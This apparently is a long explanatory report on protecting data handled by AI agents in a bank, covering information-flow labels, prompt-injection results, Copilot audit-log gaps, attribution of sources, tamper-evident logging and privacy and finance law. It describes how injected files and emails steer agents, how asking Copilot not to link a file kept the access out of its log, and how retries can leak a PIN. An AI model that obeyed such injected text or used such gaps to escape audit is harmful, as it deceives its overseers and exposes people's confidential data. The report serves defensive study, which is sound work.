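The researchers' own agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The improvement comes partly from endorsement, which lets Randori declare in its plan that it will trust a particular file. Both successful attacks exploited endorsement in the task of reading a file and paying as it instructs. When the researchers removed endorsement, the software blocked that attack but also legitimate tasks that depended on a file.

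They also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. Separating planning from reading is generally enough to stop those attacks, so an overall success rate is a poor measure of how well the labels work, and the other 47 combinations are a better test.

The benchmark may account for some of the lost work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Garby et al., 2026) describes a system that enforces similar policies through a programming language. The system completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Many of those tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". An office that never asks its assistant to follow instructions on strangers' web pages should lose less.

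In their February planning study, Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to agents with labels. Those agents had to finish without any human approval, while undefended agents could act freely. In practice, a careful company would make a person approve an undefended agent's important actions. The study therefore counts approvals for every agent. An agent without labels needs approval for every action with consequences, while an agent with labels needs it only when a call breaks the policy. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

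| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 24% | 48 |
| Basic agent with labels | 36% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59% | About 17 |

Prudentia is an improved version of FIDES. Its planner can see the labels and policies, so it can avoid blocked actions without trial and error, and it must justify looking inside a variable first. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals where FIDES needed 37, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73 against 76 per cent). These results are a good argument for labels in an office where someone would otherwise approve every message.

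Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on longer business workflows, in which the agent still has work to do after reading restricted data. APPA completed 88 to 90 per cent of runs with three current models, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. Two versions of FIDES that they set up themselves completed 36 to 46 per cent of runs and let attacks through in 26 to 35 per cent.

That comparison is weak evidence about FIDES, because the versions it used lacked several of the rules that the tests checked, such as exact recipients and required approvals. Comparing APPA with reduced versions of itself is more informative. With one of the models, completion fell from 88 to 57 per cent without forked contexts, and to 35 per cent when the software blocked a call without suggesting a permitted alternative, though attacks still never succeeded. Much of an agent's usefulness under label restrictions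 therefore seems to depend on what happens after the software blocks a call.

### FLOWSEAL and its criticism of FIDES

FLOWSEAL, which Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, deals directly with confidentiality. It keeps a register of sensitive records that lists their owners and permitted recipients. When the agent tries to write or share anything, software outside the model checks the destination and which records the agent has read. If the recipient isn't already approved, a separate model compares the draft with those records and outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model has no access to the conversation, so a misleading request can't influence it directly.

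This is one way to avoid label creep. For a post about holiday rules, the checking model would receive the takeover file, the HR note and the draft, and could let the draft through. In tests against eight kinds of attack, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of sensitive items. On the shared-page trick that defeated written consent rules, it reduced leakage from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent. It completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences.

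But the decision to release still depends on a model's judgement. The confidentiality proof explicitly excludes cases where the checking model wrongly answers "SAFE", and the tests excluded prompt injection. FLOWSEAL improves on asking the agent to remember its privacy rules because it guarantees that the check takes place, but it can't guarantee that the check gives the right answer.

As Costa and colleagues describe FIDES, ordinary software compares the labels and stops any call that fails. The model chooses which calls to attempt but can't approve them. This conflicts with Shim and colleagues' criticism that the language model in FIDES performs all policy enforcement, which would make it vulnerable to their tricks. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, partly because it didn't fit their benchmark.

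A narrower criticism of FIDES is fair, because under the policy that accepts either rule, it would release a secret to the wrong reader whenever the context counted as trusted. The trick could work if a colleague's shared page were labeled "trusted". It would fail if the reader rule applied to every message, because the colleague isn't on the record's list.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these systems depend on someone labelling the sources correctly. If HR saves a copy of the note in a folder open to all staff, the software will give the copy the folder's list of readers, and every later check will allow its release. A rule that labels all internal files as trusted will mislabel a spreadsheet that contains text pasted from a supplier.

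APPA marks results from unlabelled tools as unknown and lets the agent work with them until a check depends on the missing label. Approved software must then supply the label, or the call fails. This allows gradual labelling, but APPA can't detect an incorrect label.

The software must also be able to tell what an action does. A call to a posting tool specifies the channel and the text, so the reader rule is easy to apply. An agent that works by clicking in a browser produces only a click at a screen position. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest checking the web requests that such clicks produce, because those identify the message and its destination.

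Finally, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises the question of how finely to label data. A single label for Dana's mailbox would be far too strict for most of the emails in it. Labelling each sentence would be more accurate, but the model mixes the sentences as soon as it reads them together.

### Tasks that depend on hidden data

Hidden variables work best when the planner can choose every step in advance, as it can for "Summarise these files and send the result to Lee". If the task is "Do whatever the client's email asks", the planner can't choose a tool until it has read the request. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks and found that the steps depended on the data in 5 per cent of workspace tasks, 10 per cent of travel tasks, and about 43 per cent of banking and Slack tasks.

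A fixed-format answer solves this when the developer can list the possible requests, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. For anything else, the assistant must either read the text and accept the label or ask a person. *Language-Based Agent Control* offers a useful compromise by letting the model that reads untrusted text use tools when the labels permit each call. That model could, for example, look something up on a public website but not send a payment.

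### Too many approvals

Every blocked call can become a question for Dana, and people who are asked too many questions start approving by reflex. Endorsement can reduce the number of questions. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, endorsing an email that contains ten tasks lets the agent carry out all of them after one user decision instead of ten.

The single decision is also riskier because Dana would have to notice a hostile eleventh task in the email. If Dana missed it, the software would treat it as trusted. The figures on approvals assume that people reject every attack, but tired people let some through. Kolluri and colleagues allow endorsement but leave out general declassification, because whether a secret may be shared depends too much on the situation. For confidential data, they prefer that the user approve each call, which at least lets the software show Dana the recipient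 and the exact text.

### Guarantees weaker than noninterference

None of the practical systems guarantees full noninterference, under which Priya would see the same thing whether or not the HR note existed. FIDES is designed to provide a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which controls where data go but not what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the assistant contacts a recruitment agency only when an HR note mentions an absence. Even if the message contained only public facts, the agency would still learn that someone will be away.

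To prevent this, the software would have to forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive for useful work. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input, and it doesn't cover leaks through clues such as timing.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss this kind of inference too. For example, a program might set a flag to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the flag keeps its original public label. The program can then email the flag to anyone, revealing that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries when a program fails, and whether the policy blocked each attempt can reveal one bit, so fourteen attempts would be enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

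Their own system does better, with a machine-checked proof that secrets can't affect the public results of any program in it, except through whether the program finishes. The proof covers programs that a language model writes while the agent is running, and it applies to the actual software that calls the model. The guarantee still assumes correct labels, and a program that endorses untrusted data loses some integrity protection. The current version also requires all data sources to be part of the program, so applying the proof to a bank's live mail and document servers would take further work.

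## Why audit logs do not show which source shaped an answer

Few organisations have a machine-checked proof of how their agents handle data, so they check the logs when someone questions an answer. Suppose the analyst complains in June that the summary posted in March revealed the medical leave. The bank's logs may show that Dana's assistant opened the HR note shortly before it wrote the summary, but they can't show whether the note affected the summary.

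### Four questions about one post

An auditor who investigates the post needs a different record for each of four questions.

| Question | Record that answers it | Whether ordinary logs contain it |
|---|---|---|
| What could the assistant read? | The access lists and the token's limits, as they stood in March | Yes, if the bank keeps old versions |
| What entered the context window? | The full prompt, or a list of every item in it with its version | Often only in part |
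| What influenced the post? | A comparison with what the model would have written without each source | No |
| Who authorised the post? | The delegated token, and any approval of that exact text | Only if the assistant has its own identity and the approval is specific |

The second question is about provenance, the record of where data came from. The third is about influence, and the two answers can differ even for a single word. Suppose the stranger's email persuades the assistant to write to Omar, and the assistant takes Omar's address from the bank's directory. The address comes from a trusted source, but the stranger's email led the assistant to use it. Santos-Grueiro's system therefore tracks influence as well as where the text came from. It lists everything that might have affected each important part of an action, and rejects the action if the list is incomplete.

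Such a list is deliberately cautious, like label tracking. It can include all four of Dana's sources without showing that any particular one affected the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating the sources' effects inside a model as an open research challenge.

### What a Copilot record contains

According to Microsoft's documentation, each Copilot audit record identifies the user, the time, the application and the model version. It lists every file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed, with its sensitivity label, and notes whether a policy blocked the access. A flag marks resources in which Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection.

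Copilot's audit record lists the files Copilot opened, but it has no field showing whether a file influenced the answer. A file that Copilot opened and ignored therefore looks the same as one it paraphrased. The record also contains identifiers for the user's prompt and Copilot's reply, but not the text of either.

An investigator has to get the text of a chat from outside the audit log. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft describes another tool that "attempts to retrieve" the chat, but it may not succeed. According to *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026), an investigator can find the user, the time and the files but no prompt, either because the text never reached Purview, Microsoft's compliance system, or because the investigator lacks permission to read it.

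### Files missing from the Copilot log

For a time, Copilot's audit log could also omit the files Copilot had accessed. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed the fault on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that reads the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* recounts that Copilot normally summarised a file and logged the access. When Korman asked it not to link to the file, it still gave the summary, but the log entry didn't mention the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents unnoticed. The omission could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found it.

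Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, which told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on the 17th. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but declined to give it an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. These replies come from Korman's account. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, also records that Microsoft fixed the flaw without notifying customers.

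Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the fault before Korman reported it, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. The fix appears to work. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which Copilot again had to summarise a file without linking to it, and this time the audit record listed the files.

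Nobody has published a count of the incomplete records, so if a file doesn't appear in a log from before 18 August 2025, a customer can't rule out that Copilot accessed it.

A second gap affected changes to the agents themselves. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025 Microsoft's log did not record four kinds of administrative action. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and published the new version. An outsider could then have questioned the agent anonymously. Because Microsoft logs Copilot interactions only for signed-in users, the bank would have had no record of the changes or the conversation.

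Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025. When Datadog retested in November, two were missing again, and one of these later appeared only some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. A bank that relies on such a log should test it regularly by performing each action and checking for the record.

### Influence as a change in probability

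Even a complete log wouldn't answer the third question, because influence depends on something that didn't happen. The auditor needs to know what the assistant would have written without the HR note. For one particular post, the usual measure is

influence of source i = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without i)

- *y* is the post that the assistant wrote.
- *C* is everything in the context window.
- *p* is the probability that the model would write exactly that post.

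Suppose the model would write the post with probability 0.002 with the note present and 0.000002 without it. The note made the post 1,000 times as likely, so its score is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. A source that made no difference scores 0. To measure influence on everything the assistant might have written, the auditor would compare the probabilities of all possible posts, as in the noninterference test.

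This method, leave-one-out testing, takes one model run with the full prompt and one with each source removed in turn. It requires the probability the model assigns to an existing text. Many commercial services don't provide this, so an auditor may have to generate new posts and compare those.

### Two files that state the same salary

Leave-one-out testing can fail badly when sources overlap. Suppose the assistant tells Priya that a colleague earns £80,000, and both a payroll file and an offer letter in its context state that figure. An answer scores 1 if it gives the salary and 0 if it doesn't. The score stays at 1 when either file is removed and drops to 0 only when both are removed.

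Removing the payroll file changes the score by 1 − 1 = 0, because the offer letter still supplies the figure. Removing the offer letter also changes it by 0. The test would therefore show no influence from either file, although the salary could only have come from them.

Similar errors occur in measured workflows. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a reference method gave three agent roles scores of 3, 11 and 0. Leave-one-out testing gave them 0, 8 and 0, missing the first role's contribution.

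The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, avoids this. It adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. With two files there are two orders. The payroll file adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The offer letter also gets ½. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) works through the same numbers for two identical models and notes that each gets credit even though either one is redundant given the other.

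An auditor could also misread these halves as meaning that the model took half the salary figure from each file, or that it used both files. Leave-one-out testing correctly shows that withholding the payroll file would not have prevented the disclosure. The Shapley value is better for finding every file that could have supplied the salary.

It also takes far more computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that an exact calculation needs a score for every combination of sources, or 2ᵈ scores for *d* sources. Ten sources take 1,024 runs, and 20 take 1,048,576.

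To check a boundary, the bank often only needs to know whether anything Priya isn't allowed to read affected her answer. It can test this by removing all of that material at once. The salary would disappear along with the two files. This takes two runs, but it doesn't identify the file responsible.

| Method | Runs for 10 sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one source at a time | 11 | Sources with the same content all score zero |
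| Exact Shapley value | 1,024 | Cost, and it doesn't show which source the model used |
| Remove all restricted sources together | 2 | Doesn't identify the source |

These counts apply only if one run is enough to score each combination. If the auditor has to compare freshly generated answers, each combination needs many runs.

### Cheaper estimates

Researchers have tried to get similar scores from fewer runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimates Shapley values for retrieved documents with about ten runs per document, or about 100 for ten documents. The estimate assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents found for the same question tend to overlap. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares leave-one-out scores with Shapley values and finds them reasonable when computation is limited,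 but less accurate.

For very long prompts, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer an estimate with a proven error limit. Instead of deleting sources one by one, their method slightly reduces the attention on many of them in random combinations and works out the separate effects from the results. To estimate every leave-one-out score to within about *ε*, it needs a number of runs proportional to

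√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The formula doesn't include the number of sources. Without the constant factor, it gives about 15 for an error of 0.1 and about 215 for an error of 0.01, whether the prompt contains 1,000 tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, when the prompt is long enough, no method of this kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee holds only if the model's output responds smoothly enough to these reductions. They checked this on one 12-paragraph prompt with a one-billion-parameter model, and acknowledge that removing the paragraphs one by one might have been faster. The method also needs access to the model's internals. Even when it is faster, it would still give the two salary files a score of zero, because it estimates leave-one-out scores.

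Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured the accuracy of four existing attribution methods. On Llama 3 8B, keeping only the passage that each method ranked highest preserved between 25 and 50 per cent of the accuracy that the full context had added. Removing that passage reduced the gain by between 6 and 75 per cent, depending on the method. An auditor who looked only at the top-ranked passage would often miss much of what the answer depended on.

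They also found that scores become unreliable when the model has already learned the material in training. Removing a passage then changes little, because the model can produce the same answer without it. A low score could mean that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents. If the bank had trained its model on old personnel files, a low score for the HR note would be weak evidence that the post contained nothing confidential.

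Agents add another difficulty because a model also reads its own earlier output. Suppose the assistant first writes a plan that mentions the medical leave, then writes the post from the plan. If the auditor removes the HR note but keeps the plan, the post barely changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence from the prompt through each piece of generated text, and reports that earlier methods ignore these intermediate steps. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) separately scores the parts of a model's written reasoning. In an agent, the note's influence can also pass through searches, memory entries and sub-agents, so a proper test would repeat the whole task without the note.

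### Citations and the model's own explanation

An assistant's citations may not show which sources shaped its answer, though asking for them would take much less work. The model writes citations the same way it writes the rest of the answer, and nothing ensures that they match the computation that produced it. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) notes that an instruction to cite is "soft", so the model may not follow it. Requiring one source per sentence discourages answers that combine several documents, and a model may overlook a document in the middle of a long prompt. In the Slack AI attack, the answer didn't cite the attacker's message.

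Citations are still useful for checking facts. If the assistant cites page 12 of the handbook for the holiday rules, Dana can read that page and confirm that it supports the sentence. This doesn't show whether another source affected the sentence. If the HR note had prompted the assistant to quote the rules on sick pay, the citation would still be correct.

The bank could also ask the assistant why it mentioned sick pay. The answer would be more text predicted from the prompt, produced without any record of the model's attention weights. The explanation may be right, but the auditor would need a removal test to check it. Some influences would be very hard to put into words, like the trace that a hidden PIN left in lists of random numbers.

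### Rerunning an old answer

A removal test run in June has to recreate the conditions from March. The same prompt can produce a different post each time, so a run with the HR note and a run without it may differ even if the note had no effect. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources of a search answer, repeated its whole evaluation three times to reduce this variation.

Ruling out a rare disclosure takes many more runs. If a prompt leads the assistant to mention the leave 3 per cent of the time, 100 runs have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no mention (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An auditor who sees no mention in 100 runs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per cent.

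The model may also have changed. Copilot's records include the model version, but the bank can't rerun a version that the provider has withdrawn. Testing a newer version may give a different result, even if both versions write similar posts. Trinh and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further and compared the rankings of passages before and after. Agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. That training taught the model some of the passages, so an ordinary update might change the rankings less.

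The search index, the assistant's memory and the files have probably changed since March too. The bank would need the exact prompt and any settings that affect how the model picks tokens.

### Actions under the wrong name and outside the log

The fourth question, who authorised the post, is easier to answer if the assistant acts under its own name. Microsoft does this for some agents. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) explains that each managed agent gets an identity in the company directory, with named owners and its own sign-in log. Customers may need an extra licence for these features. Copilot also logs its file access as a Copilot interaction, so an investigator can distinguish it from direct access by the user.

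This identifies the agent, but a sign-in log doesn't show that Dana approved the wording of a post. To show that, the bank needs a record of the text Dana saw and of Dana's decision.

Some actions also take place outside the systems the bank monitors. Other companies' assistants can read files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, on behalf of a signed-in user. Microsoft warns that such connections can move data out of the customer's environment into external systems. Microsoft sells a competing product, but the problem is real. The bank's log might show that the outside assistant fetched the takeover file, but the prompt, the answer and any later tool calls would be in another company's records.

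### Records that nobody can quietly change

An attacker who takes over an agent might also delete the evidence. Surapani and colleagues report that NIST has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap, and wants logs that the agents can't alter.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built such a log. It records the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed and which sources the agent retrieved. A hash function turns each record into a short code that would be different if a single letter changed, and each record includes the previous record's code. If someone edits record 500, its code no longer matches the copy in record 501.

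The recorder also computes a code for each batch of 100 records and publishes it on a public blockchain. The code contains none of the bank's data, but it prevents the bank from keeping two versions of its history and showing the more convenient one. In tests on artificial logs, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and substituted history, with no false alarms. Without the published codes, it detected none of the substituted histories.

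The overhead is low, at about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record. 100,000 records would fill about 51 megabytes. Publishing their codes would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-fee network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a chain of codes on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

These protections cover only what reaches the recorder, so if a tool call bypasses it, the chain of codes still looks intact. A tamper-evident log would therefore not have fixed the Copilot fault, in which the file's name never entered the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that handles tool calls on hardware that can prove which program is running. This would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built it.

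The recorder's list of sources is also a record of provenance. It is meant to let investigators trace which retrieved content influenced each action, but it shows only what the agent had retrieved by the time it acted.

### What to keep

A bank must store the whole prompt if it wants to repeat an old run. But auditors and support engineers would need access to the log, and under the rule for combined data, only Dana may read a prompt that contains both the takeover file and the HR note. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log may also hold personal data and details of access tokens, making it a valuable target.

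It can also create legal exposure. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, citing the law firm Redgrave, warns that if a record shows Copilot opened a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as possibly relevant, even if Copilot read it only briefly during a search.

The bank could instead store references, such as "HR note, version 3", with a hash of the contents. This log reveals much less, although someone who has the hash of a short, predictable text can test guesses against it. But if human resources has deleted version 3, nobody can rebuild the prompt, because the hash can only confirm that a surviving copy is genuine.

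Encryption helps with part of this. The flight recorder can encrypt each record's contents under a separate key, so an auditor who needs three records out of 1,000 gets three keys. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, erases the encrypted contents after a set period but keeps the hashes and decisions. After the erasure, the bank could still prove that it allowed a particular post on 4 March, but it couldn't test whether the HR note influenced it.

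Erasing one record early is harder in the flight recorder, because the batch key can regenerate the key for every record in the batch. The bank has to destroy or replace the batch key without losing the other 99 records.

A reasonable compromise is to keep old versions of each source on its own server, under its own access list, and store only references in the log. An authorised auditor could then rebuild Dana's prompt for as long as those versions are kept. The retention periods have to match, which takes some coordination. Microsoft, for example, is separating its retention rules for Copilot conversations from those for Teams and adding rules for Copilot's memory (Redmond, 2026, *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*). Nobody can repeat the run exactly once human resources permanently erases the HR note, whichever log the bank chose.

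### What the bank can prove

If the software that assembles the prompt keeps a complete record of it, the bank can prove that a source such as the HR note was absent from the context window and so couldn't have affected the text directly. To rule out indirect influence, the bank must also show that nothing derived from the note was present, including memory entries, summaries and messages from other agents.

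The bank can also prove that a monitor blocked a particular flow. Copilot's records can name the policy that stopped it from reading a file, and a check before the posting tool can log the text, the channel and the refusal. That log shows that the post didn't go out through that tool, but the bank can rule out other routes only if they all pass through a monitor. Santos-Grueiro makes a similarly limited claim for the records of allowed actions, which establish that someone with authority permitted the action but not that the model ignored a stranger's text.

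Both kinds of proof work best if the bank sets up the run around who will read the output. When a separate model writes the channel summary from only the handbook and the conference email, the auditor doesn't have to measure the HR note's influence. The prompt for that summary also contains only material that Lee, Omar and Priya may all read, so the bank can keep it in full without creating a new store of mixed secrets.

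## What privacy, health, finance and AI law require

The bank usually can't prove what influenced a sentence the assistant writes, and how much that matters depends on what the law requires the bank to show. Suppose the bank has offices in Frankfurt, London and New York. Privacy law then covers the HR note, securities law covers the takeover file, and the EU's AI Act may cover the assistant itself. Most of these rules are older than AI agents and regulate purposes, people and records, so someone has to work out how they apply to a prompt that holds several files at once.

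### Purpose and necessity under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), governs personal data in the EU, and the UK has its own amended version. The principle of purpose limitation requires the bank to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes.

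Both principles assume that someone can state the purpose of each use of the HR note. Human resources recorded the leave to manage pay and absence. Arranging cover fits that purpose fairly well, but a general summary for the team channel doesn't. Once the note is in the assistant's context window, the assistant can use it for whatever Dana asks next, and nothing in the prompt limits the note to one purpose.

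The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Based on that report, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises against defining a purpose very broadly just because an agent can do many things. "Helping staff with their work" would be too broad, since it would cover all four of Dana's sources and almost any use of them. The compliance company NAVEX quotes the ICO as saying that specifying a purpose for each stage also helps an organisation show that it complied. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the report explicitly says that it is not guidance, so its legal weight is limited.

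A month later, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, went into more detail. It compares an agent that books an employee's travel with an office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same job. The analysis of purpose and minimisation is the same for all three. So if a human secretary could lawfully read the HR note to arrange cover, the bank needs no new legal basis for an agent that does the same, provided the agent involves no additional processing.

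That condition is easy to break. If an outside company runs the model, it becomes a new recipient of the note. The assistant may also record the leave in its memory. AEPD warns that a model serving many tasks can accumulate logs about all of them, bringing together personal data that the organisation gathered for unrelated reasons.

To illustrate minimisation, the guidance describes an agent checking whether one employee is invited to an event. Instead of downloading the whole guest list, the agent could ask the organiser about that one person. Similarly, the bank could give the assistant the number of available analysts instead of the HR note. To show that it minimises data, the bank could keep a description of the data each task needs and a log of the data the assistant fetched. Ordinary access logs can be enough for this, because the duty covers what the assistant read, whether or not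 it affected the answer.

AEPD describes agent memory designs ranging from a single store, where the agent decides what to use, to separate stores for each activity, case and user. It considers separation between activities the minimum an organisation should ensure, so that, for instance, login details a user gave for one purpose are not available for another. This comes close to requesting separate contexts, although it appears in guidance, not in the regulation.

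Medical leave also counts as health data, which the GDPR forbids organisations to process unless a listed exception applies, such as carrying out duties under employment law. That exception may well cover human resources and Dana, but it is hard to find one that covers telling Priya. The March post was therefore probably unlawful, however good the bank's security was.

### Security, access and erasure

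The GDPR's security duty is more flexible. Article 5, which Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data* reproduces, requires "appropriate technical or organisational measures" against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. Which measures are appropriate depends on the risk, the cost and the state of the art. Article 5 also requires the organisation to demonstrate its compliance, a principle called accountability.

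The EU's Court of Justice explained how these two duties fit together in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, decided in December 2023 after hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. A breach alone doesn't prove that the security measures were inappropriate, but an organisation sued for damages has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The bank could therefore lose if it kept no evidence, even if its choices were sensible.

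Hard isolation is one way to meet this duty, and the bank could argue for others. Its case would be weak if its only protection were a sentence in the system message, because health data carry a high risk and software that compares who can read a document with who is in a channel already exists. As more deployers adopt such checks, a bank without them will find its choice harder to defend.

AEPD suggests the "Rule of 2", which comes from browser security, as a minimum. Under this rule, an agent should have human supervision if it processes text from uncontrolled sources, has access to sensitive information and takes automatic actions. Dana's assistant does all three. If the bank removed the stranger's email, the rule would allow the assistant to read the HR note and post automatically, so long as the bank guaranteed the security of the information. AEPD points out that the rule concentrates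 on cybersecurity and leaves out duties such as data minimisation.

People also have a right to find out what an organisation has done with their data. In *Pankki S*, a June 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why the bank's staff had consulted his records, but not normally which employees had done so. The analyst could make the same request about the HR note. If the log showed only that the assistant opened the note at 10:14, the bank could not use it to explain why, so it would also need to record the task. AEPD adds that such a request may also cover the prompts employees type.

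The duty to erase personal data is stricter than the duty to secure them, because taking reasonable care isn't enough. Under Article 17, reproduced in *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017), the bank must erase personal data without undue delay when, for example, it no longer needs them for the purpose for which it collected them. Exceptions cover legal duties to keep records and the defence of legal claims. If no exception applies, a bank that deletes the HR note but can't find the memory entries and summaries made from it has probably not complied. AEPD therefore wants both memory and logs designed from the start so that people can exercise their rights. Deletion tests on the derived copies would be the best evidence that the bank has erased the data.

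### Patient records under HIPAA

US health privacy law wouldn't protect the analyst's HR note. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most health care providers (such as hospitals), claims clearing houses and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Its privacy rules exclude records an organisation holds as an employer.

HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, in section 164.502(b) of the federal health regulations, requires "reasonable efforts" to limit the patient information used, disclosed or requested to what the purpose requires. A hospital has to identify which groups of staff need which kinds of information and restrict their access accordingly. The standard therefore depends on separating access by job. A billing clerk, for example, may need the code for a scan but not the patient's psychiatric history.

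The standard doesn't apply when a health care provider requests or receives information for treatment. It also doesn't apply to information given to the patient, uses the patient has authorised, disclosures required by law, disclosures to the health department for enforcement, or anything needed to comply with HIPAA's rules. The treatment exception doesn't cover use of a record inside the hospital, though the hospital's policy may give treating doctors the whole record if the policy justifies doing so.

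Within one session, an agent can move from work that is exempt from HIPAA's minimum necessary standard to work that is not. Suppose a doctor's AI assistant requests a patient's full record from another hospital to plan treatment, which is exempt. An hour later, the doctor asks it to write to the insurer about one scan. The standard applies to the letter because it is a disclosure for payment, but the patient's psychiatric history is still in the context window. The hospital could start a new context for the letter and supply only the pages about the scan. A list of those pages would be good evidence of reasonable effort.

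HIPAA also requires audit controls: hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine" activity in systems holding electronic patient information. The rule doesn't list what a log must contain or require it to show which document shaped an answer. It does require that the activity be examined, so a complete log that nobody reviews would fall short.

European human rights law can be more demanding. In *I v Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at her hospital had read her patient file. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations, listed departments instead of people, and deleted this information when the file went back to the archive. The nurse lost in the Finnish courts because she couldn't prove that anyone had read her file. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated her right to private life. It required practical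 protection "to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access", and objected to making her bear the consequences of the hospital's poor records.

### Information barriers in finance

An information barrier keeps what one part of a financial firm knows away from another part that could misuse it. In the US, section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse of important information that isn't public. A firm can breach this duty even if nobody trades on the information. In 2012 Goldman Sachs paid $22 million to settle charges over weekly "huddles", in which its research analysts discussed trading ideas with its traders. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the firm's policies didn't adequately address the risk that analysts could share confidential information about upcoming research.

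An AI assistant that reads both research drafts and traders' messages poses much the same risk as a huddle between analysts and traders. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has made no exception for such assistants. It regards its existing rules as technology-neutral, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025). Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the annual report that FINRA published on 9 December 2025 as its first to discuss the risks of AI agents. FINRA warns that agents working with sensitive data may unintentionally store, disclose or misuse it, and that long chains of steps can make an outcome hard to trace.

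In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules allow a firm to withhold one department's information from another department's clients if a barrier separates the two departments. Under the market-abuse regulation, a firm that traded while it held inside information is not presumed to have used it if the firm's arrangements effectively ensured that no natural person who made or influenced the decision to trade had the information. The firm must also not have encouraged any such person to trade.

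The words "natural person" are hard to apply when an AI assistant holds the information. Suppose a trader who knows nothing about the takeover asks an assistant which shares to buy, and the assistant's memory contains the deal papers. The bank could argue that no natural person who influenced the trade had the information. A regulator could reply that the bank's arrangements weren't effective, because they let the deal papers reach the assistant advising the trader. The regulator's argument seems stronger, since the defence exists for firms that kept the information away from the decision.

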